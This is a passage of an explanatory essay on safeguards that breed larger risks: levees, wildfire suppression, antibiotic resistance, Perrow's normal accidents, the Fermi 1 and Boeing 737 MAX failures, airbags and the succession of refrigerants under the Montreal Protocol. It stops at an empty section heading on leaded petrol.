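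The table leaves out the value of new building behind a levee. In the last row, the town's expected loss has doubled, but it has twenty times as much property, and each house is ten times less likely to flood in a given year. This can happen without anyone forgetting the flood risk. As with risk compensation, people may sensibly give up some of their new safety for something else they want.

The bargain is less sensible when somebody else pays for the flood damage. In CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk And Long Term Damage* (2016), the geologist Nicholas Pinter criticises the levees around Natomas, a district of Sacramento, saying they were built to encourage billions of dollars of construction. The developers took the profits, and residents and taxpayers carry the long-term risk. White made the same complaint about federal policy in 1945, and he liked insurance partly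 because premiums that matched the danger would make owners consider it before building.

### Putting out the mild fires

A fire in damp undergrowth is much easier to put out than one in the treetops during a drought, so when crews attack every fire, most of those that escape are severe. The mild fires would have burned dead wood and brush. Without them, this fuel collects on the forest floor and makes later fires harder to stop. Foresters call this the fire suppression paradox. The fuel builds up in years without severe fires, much as houses build up behind a levee in years without floods.

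In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to measure a more immediate effect, which they call the suppression bias. If crews remove mild fires more often than severe ones, the remaining fires will be more severe on average, even if the amount of fuel never changes. The researchers needed a simulation because there are hardly any landscapes where people let every fire burn, which leaves little to compare a real forest with.

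Each run of the model started 1,000 fires on random days of a 150-day season, each with its own weather, and replayed every fire under five policies. In one, nobody fought the fire. In three others, crews arrived after four hours, two hours or one hour and put out mild fire more easily than intense fire. Under the fifth, which Kreider and colleagues call progressive suppression, crews left mild fire mostly alone and fought intense fire harder. The researchers repeated the simulation at 25 levels of dryness with fuel held constant, then at 25 levels of fuel with dryness held constant. Each set of levels represented 240 years of change and, with 40 repetitions, included five million simulated fires.

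Putting out the mild fires under the most aggressive policy made average severity about 0.2 higher, on a scale from 0 to 3, than when nobody fought the fires. Without firefighting, it would have taken 102 years of climate change to raise severity that much, or 102 years of fuel build-up. The model varied firefighting, climate and fuel separately and didn't try to reproduce any real forest's history, so these results don't mean that each caused a third of the rise in severity that foresters have observed. The comparison with climate also assumes very high greenhouse gas emissions. If the climate dries more slowly, it would take more than 102 years to have the same effect.

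Average severity can rise even when harm does not. Suppose that 100 hectares would burn, 80 of them mildly and 20 severely, and that crews save 70 of the mild ones. The severe share rises from 20 percent to 67 percent, but the severely burned area is still 20 hectares. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that the most aggressive policy reduced the total area burned in the simulation. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a 2013 simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, found that strong active suppression could cut the burned area by up to about 89 percent, with little difference between climates.

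So the suppression bias alone doesn't show that firefighting backfires. The stronger argument is that suppression leaves behind fuel that mild fires would have burned. The model left out this effect because it simulated every fire as if there had been no earlier ones. Kreider and colleagues therefore think their results may understate the full effect of suppression. They also expect people who see only the worst fires to be less willing to let mild ones burn, which would keep the aggressive policy in place.

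Under the most aggressive simulated policy, the largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of the burned area, compared with 4 percent when nobody fought them. In the actual American record, the figure is 98 percent. Progressive suppression reduced severity the most. The share of each fire that burned severely was about 17 percent lower than with no firefighting, roughly the effect of returning to the climate of 17 years earlier. But crews can't always let a mild fire burn, particularly near houses, and people keep building more houses in places that burn.

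Land managers can also light mild fires themselves when the weather is right, a practice called prescribed burning. Later wildfires tend to be less severe where managers have done this, because there is less fuel left. The benefit fades as dead wood and brush collect again, so managers have to keep burning. Repeated burning means more frequent light smoke, and managers sometimes lose control of a fire. In 2022 two planned burns in New Mexico escaped, merged and became the largest wildfire in the state's recorded history.

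### What antibiotics leave behind

Kreider and colleagues compare aggressive firefighting to the overuse of antibiotics, because both remove the weak and leave the strong. The comparison is useful, but bacteria, unlike severe fires, reproduce. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, of which 100 resist a certain drug. The drug kills all but one in ten million of the others, which leaves about 100 of those too. Resistant bacteria were one in ten million before the treatment and are now half of the survivors. The patient's immune system may well kill both kinds. If it doesn't, the resistant ones can multiply with little competition and spread to other people, and the drug will help those people much less.

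This process is selection. It requires only that a treatment reach some of its targets and miss others, and that the ones it misses can increase. No one has to take more risks or build anything. Training that removes only the visible faults of an AI model raises a similar worry.

The most thorough estimate of the damage is *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, which covers 204 countries and territories and appeared in *The Lancet* in 2024. It estimates both deaths attributable to resistance, which would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs, and deaths associated with resistance, which would not have happened if the patients had had no infection. *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*, a review of possible new treatments, gives the totals for 2021 as 1.14 million attributable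 deaths and 4.71 million associated ones.

In 2019 resistance caused about 1.27 million of the 8.9 million deaths from bacterial infections, or one in seven. A working antibiotic would have saved these people, so the figure roughly measures how much of the benefit of antibiotics is lost to resistance. Most of them would probably also have died in the era before penicillin. This evidence doesn't suggest that people would be better off without antibiotics.

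Antibiotics also do some new harm by killing harmless gut bacteria that keep *Clostridioides difficile* in check, which can then multiply and cause severe diarrhoea. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that *C. difficile* killed 11,339 hospital patients in 2023, though Discover Magazine's *New CDC Report Puts Drug-Resistant Infections at 9.7 Million and 50,800 Deaths* notes that the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 25,283.

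The same report, published in 2026, puts American deaths from all the germs it covers at 50,800 a year. The CDC's 2019 estimate was 35,000, but the agency has changed its methods, and *CDC Warns Of Rising Drug-Resistant Infections And Deaths In US* (dpa-AFX) cautions that the two figures can't be compared directly. The trend is clearer in Europe. *Veszélyes baktériumok terjednek Európában* (Origo, 2026) reports that bloodstream infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae* that resists carbapenems, drugs for serious infections, have risen 72 percent in the European Union since 2019.

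The *Lancet* study forecasts 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050. Its forecast total for 2025 to 2050 is about 39 million, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques* (2026). About two-thirds of the deaths in 2050 would be among people aged 70 or over.

Among children under five, deaths attributable to resistance fell from 488,000 in 1990 to 193,000 in 2021 because vaccination and other measures prevented infections. A child who never catches pneumonia doesn't need an antibiotic for it, so prevention saves the child without selecting for resistance. More careful prescribing also helps. *C. difficile* infections in the United States fell by 9 percent between 2018 and 2023, and the CDC credits both better infection control and more responsible use of antibiotics in hospitals. The EU aims to cut antibiotic use by 20 percent from its 2019 level by 2030, but by 2025 use had fallen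 by only 5 percent. Many unnecessary prescriptions are for children's colds and sore throats, which are often caused by viruses that antibiotics don't affect.

New drugs can replace those that stop working, until bacteria become resistant to them as well. Daniel Sabiiti (2026) reports in *Global Report Warns of Major Antibiotic Access Gaps in Africa* that the large drug companies in one survey had 60 antibiotic projects in 2026, down from 92 in 2021. The *Lancet* study estimates that new drugs against one major class of bacteria could prevent 11.1 million deaths from resistance by 2050. Better care of serious infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths. That number is much larger partly because it includes people whose infections aren't resistant.

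### Telling the cases apart

Levees, fire crews and antibiotics all work best on mild cases, but conditions that make severe cases worse can build up in the meantime. Levees and firefighting also prevent the small floods and fires that teach people what a large one might be like. This is less true of antibiotics, because resistance shows up early, as treatments fail in one patient after another.

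Many protections don't add to the risk of a larger failure later. Putting out a kitchen fire doesn't add fuel to the kitchen, and closing a streetcar's doors didn't make passengers more likely to fall off later. Even a levee may add little risk where the land is already built up. Pinter, who objects to the levees at Natomas, considers them appropriate for places such as downtown Sacramento, where valuable buildings already stood close together.

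A long period without a failure is poor evidence that a protection is one of the harmless ones. If the true chance of a flood is one in a hundred each year, a levee has a 74 percent chance of going thirty years without a flood. If the levee is weaker than its builders think and the true chance is one in fifty, it still has a 55 percent chance, and a town might not be able to tell which levee it has even after a century.

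An agency that prevents small failures can check whether it is making large ones more likely by measuring what builds up. Behind a levee, it can measure the value of property compared with similar land that has no levee. In a forest, it can measure the dead wood on the ground and the total area that burns severely each year. The average severity of the remaining fires is a less reliable measure because it can rise while the harm falls. For antibiotics, it can measure the share of resistant bacteria in samples from patients. CDC's *Antimicrobial Resistance Threats in the United States, 2021-2022* reports that the agency's laboratories tested more than 230,000 samples in those two years. If none of these measures is growing faster than it would have without the protection, preventing the small failures is probably just a gain.

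A town should also check how prepared its residents are, for example by counting how many have flood insurance or know where to go in a flood. Because it can estimate when a levee will no longer be worth its cost, it can plan for that point in advance. The hypothetical town, whose levee costs $300,000 a year, could agree to stop issuing building permits, or to raise the levee, well before the property behind it reached $70 million in value.

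## When a safety device becomes a cause of accidents

Some safety devices cause accidents rather than just failing to prevent them. Galileo described an early case. Builders stored stone columns on their sides with a pile of stones under each end, and the columns often cracked in the middle. Adding a third pile under the middle to prevent this didn't help. As Harford (2011) explains in *What we can learn from a nuclear reactor*, the end piles would settle a little and leave the column balanced on the middle one like a see-saw, until it snapped.

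The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of this kind of problem after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry summarising the theory, sorts technologies by two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that failures in different parts can combine in ways the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow each other so fast and rigidly that nobody can pause the process, substitute something else or isolate the failed part.

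A dam is tightly coupled but simple, since people can see what has gone wrong even if they can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought such systems would sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have prevented. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even though they may be very rare.

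Four failures happened together at Three Mile Island. Perrow says the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, and that three had happened before. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device, apparently an indicator light for a relief valve. The light went out when the control room sent the valve a signal to close, but the valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as their training required, and about half the core melted.

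### Why a backup can add risk

Engineers usually guard against failure by adding a backup. Suppose a cooling pump fails one time in 100 when a plant needs it (the figures are invented). If two pumps fail independently, both fail only one time in 10,000. But they may share a power supply, and if the supply fails one time in 1,000, the plant loses both pumps about one time in 900. A third pump on the same supply barely helps, because the plant still loses all three about one time in 1,000. If the third pump also introduces a fault that disables the others one time in 2,000, the chance of losing all cooling rises to about one in 670, so the plant was safer with two pumps.

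Maintenance can also be a shared cause of failure. One Lockheed airliner had three engines partly so that it could survive losing one. Mechanics left the O-ring seals off newly fitted parts on all three, and all three lost oil pressure after the plane took off from Miami.

The political scientist Scott Sagan found a more frightening example in the American nuclear forces. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it still existed. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. Had the plane hit the base, commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact for a Soviet attack, the mistake the flights were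 meant to prevent.

### The plate in the Fermi reactor

The Enrico Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan used liquid sodium as its coolant. Late in its design, someone worried that molten fuel from a meltdown might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. So engineers installed a cone-shaped guide to spread the molten fuel out, and covered it with plates of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*).

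The sodium flowed upward past these plates into the core. During 1966 at least one of them came loose, and the flow carried it up against the fuel inlets. In June, sodium was leaving some fuel assemblies 20 to 25 percent hotter than expected, and in August 40 to 47 percent hotter. Workers suspected faulty thermometers and moved some assemblies to check. On 5 October, with the reactor at about 15 percent power, radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut it down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. According to *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013), later calculations and experiments suggested that the loose metal had blocked about 97 percent of their coolant.

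*Fermi*, a summary by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, records no abnormal release of radioactivity and a restart three years and nine months after the accident. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work* (Tashimo, 1970) adds that workers installed an instrument to detect such malfunctions sooner. They also removed the remaining plates and didn't replace them, because engineers had concluded that the accident the plates guarded against couldn't happen. The plates therefore had no safety benefit to weigh against the damage.

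Fermi 1 clearly shows a safeguard causing the accident it was meant to make less serious, but it is weaker evidence that such accidents are unavoidable. Lochbaum points out that a reviewer who asked what would happen if a plate came loose could have predicted the blockage. The operators also had four months of warnings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, whose new engines burned less fuel. The MAX's new engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. When the nose was already pointing steeply up, the engine housings produced extra lift that tended to push it up further. If the nose rises too far, an aircraft can stall, meaning that its wings stop producing enough lift.

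Boeing corrected the handling with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, got too high.

The first version of MCAS was meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. At low speed the tail has to move further to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Strong g-forces don't occur in slow flight, so Boeing dropped that condition, and a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could now activate the system. If the pilots corrected the tail and the reading stayed high, MCAS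 activated again five seconds later.

Every MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) said this broke long-standing engineering principles and a requirement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company expected pilots to recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and switch off the tail's electric motor, as they would for similar faults in older 737s. Federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds. Courthouse News reports that Boeing had simulator data in which pilots took more than ten seconds, but didn't share it with the FAA.

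On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit helped the crew deal with it, and they landed safely. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft without him. They countered MCAS more than twenty times before the plane dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing then sent airlines a bulletin about the fault, and soon afterwards told them about MCAS. The FAA estimated that without a correction the MAX could crash about 15 more times over the life of the fleet, but let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots switched off the motor, as the bulletin advised, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed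 the nose down again, and 157 people died, bringing the total to 346.

The design error was to let one sensor repeatedly move the tail with enough force to crash the plane, and to rely on pilots to counter a system they hadn't heard of. An engineer could make that mistake without a deadline or a competitor. Commercial pressure helps explain why nobody corrected it. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, and presenting MCAS as an important new function would have made such training more likely. The *Final Committee Report* describes a plan to downplay MCAS and records that Boeing rejected an indicator light for it.

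The FAA might still have caught the error, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and many of its own staff didn't know how much stronger MCAS had become. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) says that Boeing cited the system's good record on a military tanker in its arguments to regulators. But the tanker's version compared two sensors.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and its movement of the tail is now limited so that pilots can still hold the nose up with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training and a working alert for sensor disagreement. Boeing counted 375,000 hours of engineering and testing and 1,300 test flights, according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for 'Horrific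 Culmination' of Failures* (2020). The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground.

Perrow distrusted redundancy such as a second sensor, but here it clearly helped. The crashes don't fit his theory well either, since one failed sensor was enough to start each of them and ordinary engineering practice would have prevented that. European regulators found in flight tests that the MAX remained stable without MCAS. If so, the original version led to 346 deaths and provided little benefit.

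The redesign didn't address Boeing's other problems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because factory workers hadn't reinstalled the bolts that held it. The failure didn't involve MCAS, and nobody died.

### Airbags

First-generation airbags also killed people, but they saved far more. When the US government wrote its airbag rule, few Americans wore seat belts, so the crash test required a bag that could protect an unbelted man of average size at 30 miles an hour. Such a bag has to inflate in about a twentieth of a second, and the blow could kill someone sitting very close to it, even in a minor crash.

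The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, attributed 296 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags, in crashes that the victims would probably otherwise have survived. The dead were 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Many of the children were unbelted, and some were babies in rear-facing seats, with their heads next to the bag. NHTSA estimates that airbags saved more than 25,000 lives over roughly the same period, so these deaths offset only about 1 percent of the benefit. If airbags saved half as many lives as the agency estimates, the offset would be about 2 percent.

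That total does not show the harm to children. Elisa Braver and colleagues estimated in 1997 that a passenger airbag made front-seat passengers as a whole 18 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash, but made children under ten 34 percent more likely to die.

In 1997 the government changed the test so that carmakers could fit weaker bags, and most did so from the 1998 model year. NHTSA's Charles Kahane later found that children up to 12 were about 45 percent less likely to die in frontal crashes with the redesigned bags than with the old ones, and that the new bags protected older passengers and drivers about as well. Parents were also moving children to the back seat in those years, which saved additional lives, but that doesn't easily explain why the children still in front were at lower risk. Later cars added sensors that weaken the bag or switch it off when a small child is in the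 seat.

Airbags had never needed as much force as carmakers first gave them to protect people, so engineers could remove much of the harm and keep the bag. Later, a different fault appeared in airbags made by the Japanese manufacturer Takata, which used a propellant that deteriorates in heat and humidity. Some of its inflators exploded and sprayed drivers with metal. These explosions have killed at least 28 people in the United States and led to the largest car recall in history.

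### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

The Takata inflators were bad parts, and better parts would have solved the problem. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many accidents involve no bad part. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, distinguish reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety depends on how parts, people and organisations behave together, so testing a valve can show whether it is reliable but not whether the plant is safe. The engineering discipline of system safety is built on this distinction.

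One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs unfolded during the descent, and the jolt produced a brief signal like the one expected at touchdown. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software had both worked correctly. A backup computer running the same program would have shut down the engines too.

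MCAS likewise did what Boeing had specified when it received readings from faulty sensors. In Leveson's method, engineers therefore start with the harm, such as a dive the crew can't stop, and identify what would have to be true for it never to happen. They then check whether anyone or anything enforces that condition, including whether pilots know what the software may do and whether regulators hear about changes to it. Kroll and colleagues make a related criticism, that AI developers treat a model's test scores as if the scores established the safety of everything built around the model.

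Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that redundancy can cause accidents, but they think he was too pessimistic because he considered almost no other remedies. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove an unnecessary connection, or shape plugs so that nobody can join the wrong wires. These changes often make a system simpler. Some protections, such as lifeboats, also work even when nobody foresaw the cause of the accident.

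Perrow wanted some technologies abandoned, but he also recommended making systems simpler and more loosely coupled, and he noted that jet engines are simpler than the piston engines they replaced. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) favours building systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the rest, but he thought this couldn't be done with existing nuclear plants. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) also held that some systems "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort".

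### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. Crews on American aircraft carriers launched and landed jets on a crowded, moving deck, and air traffic controllers handled thousands of flights a day, with few serious accidents. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations.

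They found that these organisations valued safety as much as performance, trained people constantly, and studied small mistakes before they became large ones. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, and at least three people check the setting of the cables that stop the plane. Perrow had argued that complex systems need local staff to make decisions while tightly coupled ones need central control, and that an organisation can hardly do both. The carriers seemed to do both, with a strict chain of command that still let anyone stop a landing.

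Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems aren't as complex or as tightly coupled as they look. Air traffic control keeps planes well apart and divides the sky into sectors, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. La Porte and Paula Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is hardly true of a new reactor or the space shuttle. Carrier landings also have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities.

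Perrow relied mainly on Sagan, who tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. The forces that controlled the weapons had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accident, so this was a favourable case for high-reliability theory. But Sagan found a long series of near misses, often made worse by secrecy and by units that protected themselves from blame. Perrow accepted that careful organisations have fewer ordinary failures, but he claimed that in some systems a few small failures will eventually combine however careful people are.

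But no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, and a supporter of the Berkeley group could count each near miss as a success. Roberts defined a high-reliability organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. A near miss supports her view if a trained crew or a planned barrier stopped the accident, but it supports Perrow's if luck did, because the next crew may not be lucky. For example, the third pilot on the Lion Air flight was there by chance, and at Three Mile Island, someone who arrived about two hours into the accident noticed what the others had missed.

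Rates of serious accidents alone won't settle the dispute soon. To be 95 percent confident that a type of reactor has a serious accident less than once in 10,000 years of operation, researchers need about 30,000 reactor-years without one. That would take 100 reactors 300 years. Smaller accidents are common enough to be more useful. Researchers could score many chemical plants for complexity, coupling and quality of management before looking at their accident records, then compare how often they have fires and leaks. If Perrow is right, the complex, tightly coupled plants should have more accidents even when they are as well run as the others. High-reliability theory predicts that good management will remove most of that difference.

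Perrow cites a 1999 study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured the complexity and coupling of petroleum plants and supported his theory. Commercial flying is evidence against it, since he classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled but conceded that air travel had become safer than being at home.

The scoring has to come first because an accident is easy to reclassify afterwards. In 2011 Perrow used Fukushima to illustrate the cascades that normal accidents cause. A year later, after the plant's owner admitted that it had ignored warnings about tsunamis, he wrote that Fukushima hadn't been a normal accident. He had good reason to change his mind, but investigators find mismanagement after almost every disaster. If mismanagement always means an accident isn't normal, very few accidents will count as normal, and it becomes hard to say what record of accidents would show that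 Perrow was wrong.

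## Repairs that worked, and the conditions they shared

Manufacturers have changed the gas in refrigerators and air conditioners several times in the past century, usually to remove a harm, and people have kept using the machines throughout. Each new gas brought a problem of its own. Refrigerants are therefore a good test of Ellul's claim that the problems a repair creates are larger than the ones it solves.

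A refrigerator cools food by evaporating a liquid inside the cabinet, which absorbs heat, and condensing the gas outside. In the 1920s the liquid was usually ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, and ammonia and methyl chloride can also burn. Doctors in Chicago reported 29 poisonings from leaking methyl chloride in 1928 and 1929, ten of them fatal. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) solved this problem. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, who led the General Motors team that developed them, inhaled one in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

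CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which makes them safe to breathe but also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere. There, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and each chlorine atom destroys ozone repeatedly. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that the layer was thinning sharply over Antarctica every spring. The lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

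### From CFCs to HFOs

Chemists compare refrigerants by two numbers. Ozone depletion potential is how much ozone a kilogram of the gas destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11, a common CFC. Global warming potential is how much a kilogram of the gas warms the planet over 100 years compared with a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The table gives a typical gas of each kind. The ozone treaty uses the values shown for CFC-12, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a.

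| Refrigerant | Problem it solved | Problem it brought | Ozone depletion | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia, sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride | | Poisoning, fire | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 13 |
| CFC-12 | Poisoning, fire | Ozone loss, warming | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | Most of the ozone loss | Some ozone loss, warming | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | The remaining ozone loss | Warming | 0 | 1,430 |
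| HFO-1234yf | Nearly all the warming | A lasting acid in water, mild flammability | 0 | Below 1 |

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, which makes most of them break down before they reach the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine, so they don't deplete ozone, but they still trap heat. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) have a carbon-carbon double bond that breaks easily, so they last only days in the air and don't warm the planet much.

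In practice, the sequence of gases varied by use. HFC-134a mostly replaced CFC-12, in refrigerators and cars. Many makers of air conditioners moved from HCFC-22 to a blend of HFCs called R-410A, which has a warming potential of 2,088. That switch ended the ozone loss but slightly increased the warming from each kilogram of gas.

### What the treaties required

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to phase them out by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. They also added HCFCs, which developing countries must almost entirely stop using by 2030. The treaty restricts trade in these gases with countries that haven't joined, and since 1990 a fund paid for by rich countries has helped developing countries convert their factories. Every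 country has joined.

The original treaty left out HFCs because they don't harm ozone, but governments added them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Rich countries must cut their use by 85 percent by 2036, most developing countries by 80 percent by 2045, and a group that includes India and several Gulf states by 85 percent by 2047. The World Meteorological Organization counts 164 ratifications and expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The original treaty may have avoided even more warming, because CFCs are such strong greenhouse gases. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, cites an estimate of up to 1°C avoided by 2050.

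The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the members of the Montreal Protocol, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The harm this prevented can only be estimated with models. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, in which two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. In 2013, Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated that the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

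The ozone layer itself is recovering slowly. UN agencies sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Some recent estimates for Antarctica are later, such as the 2070s in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

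One reason for the delay is that the treaty still lets factories use ozone-depleting gases as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that the emissions are delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstocks and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade. Governments discussed feedstocks at their 2025 meeting but postponed a decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

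The fund is also getting less money. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027 to 2029. Governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous three-year package was $965 million.

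### The dispute over trifluoroacetic acid

HFO-1234yf, now the standard gas in new cars in Europe and North America, breaks down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Almost every molecule of the gas becomes a molecule of TFA with the same weight, so a kilogram of leaked gas produces roughly a kilogram of acid. Rain washes the acid into rivers and groundwater, where no known process breaks it down quickly enough to help, and water companies can't easily remove it. HFC-134a also produces TFA, but from at most about a fifth of its molecules. Some pesticides and drugs produce it too.

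In June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee unanimously backed a German proposal to classify TFA as a hazard. The categories include toxic to reproduction and "very persistent and very mobile" (Food Packaging Forum, *ECHA committee recommends stricter hazard classification of forever chemical TFA*, 2026). Chemistry World's *Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant* reports that the opinion rests on animal studies and could lead to a phase-out of chemicals that release TFA.

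This kind of classification is based on the harm a substance can do at some dose, whether or not anyone receives that dose. In the rabbit study behind much of the concern, the lowest dose was 180 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. A 60-kilogram adult who drinks two litres a day of water containing 5 micrograms of TFA per litre, a high figure for European tap water, receives about a millionth of that dose. The Montreal Protocol's own panel on environmental effects judged in 2022 that TFA was unlikely to do harm at the levels then expected. A few months before the June opinion, OzonAction (2026), a UN newsletter, reported in a headline that an EU study recommended leaving fluorinated gases out of planned restrictions on "forever chemicals".

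The case for acting anyway is that the concentration of TFA can only rise while emissions continue. EIA's *European Chemical Agency supports EU-wide restriction on ‘forever chemicals’* describes an earlier opinion from the same committee, which thought TFA's toxicity was probably low but still concluded that no level of emissions of such persistent chemicals was safe. If TFA proves more harmful than expected, nobody will be able to remove it from the groundwater. That seems a stronger argument than the evidence from rabbits, at least where another refrigerant will do.

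Another refrigerant will often work. Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, lists hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide, ammonia and air as alternatives already on sale. Two of these have the kind of dangers that CFCs were meant to remove, since hydrocarbons burn and ammonia is poisonous. But a modern household refrigerator is sealed and holds perhaps 50 grams of isobutane, a hydrocarbon, while the machines of the 1920s held far more gas and leaked. Most new refrigerators in Europe already use isobutane. Large air conditioners are harder to switch to hydrocarbons, because a leak from one could fill a room with enough gas to explode.

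### Did the new problems shrink?

Ellul was right about the first step. CFCs ended a danger that had killed a few people at a time, but they would have destroyed most of the ozone layer if nobody had intervened.

After that the problems mostly got smaller. The ozone loss from each kilogram fell by about 95 percent with HCFC-22 and then to zero. Warming fell less steadily, and it depends heavily on growth in use. A switch from CFC-12 to HFC-134a reduces warming unless people use over seven times as much gas. A switch from HCFC-22 to HFC-134a stops reducing warming once use grows by 27 percent, and the world's stock of cooling machines has grown by much more than that. This is why HFCs needed their own treaty amendment. HFOs then removed nearly all the warming. Nobody can measure the harm from TFA on the same scale, but on present evidence it is a far smaller problem than losing the ozone layer.

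The later problems were also less of a surprise than the ozone loss. By the time companies chose HFCs, chemists could calculate a gas's effect on ozone and climate before anyone built a factory, and they had known since the late 1980s that some of the new gases would turn into TFA. People went ahead with HFCs knowing they would warm the planet, because protecting the ozone layer was more urgent. That was probably right, though it would have been better to set the date for phasing out HFCs at the start rather than in 2016.

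### Taking the lead out of petrol

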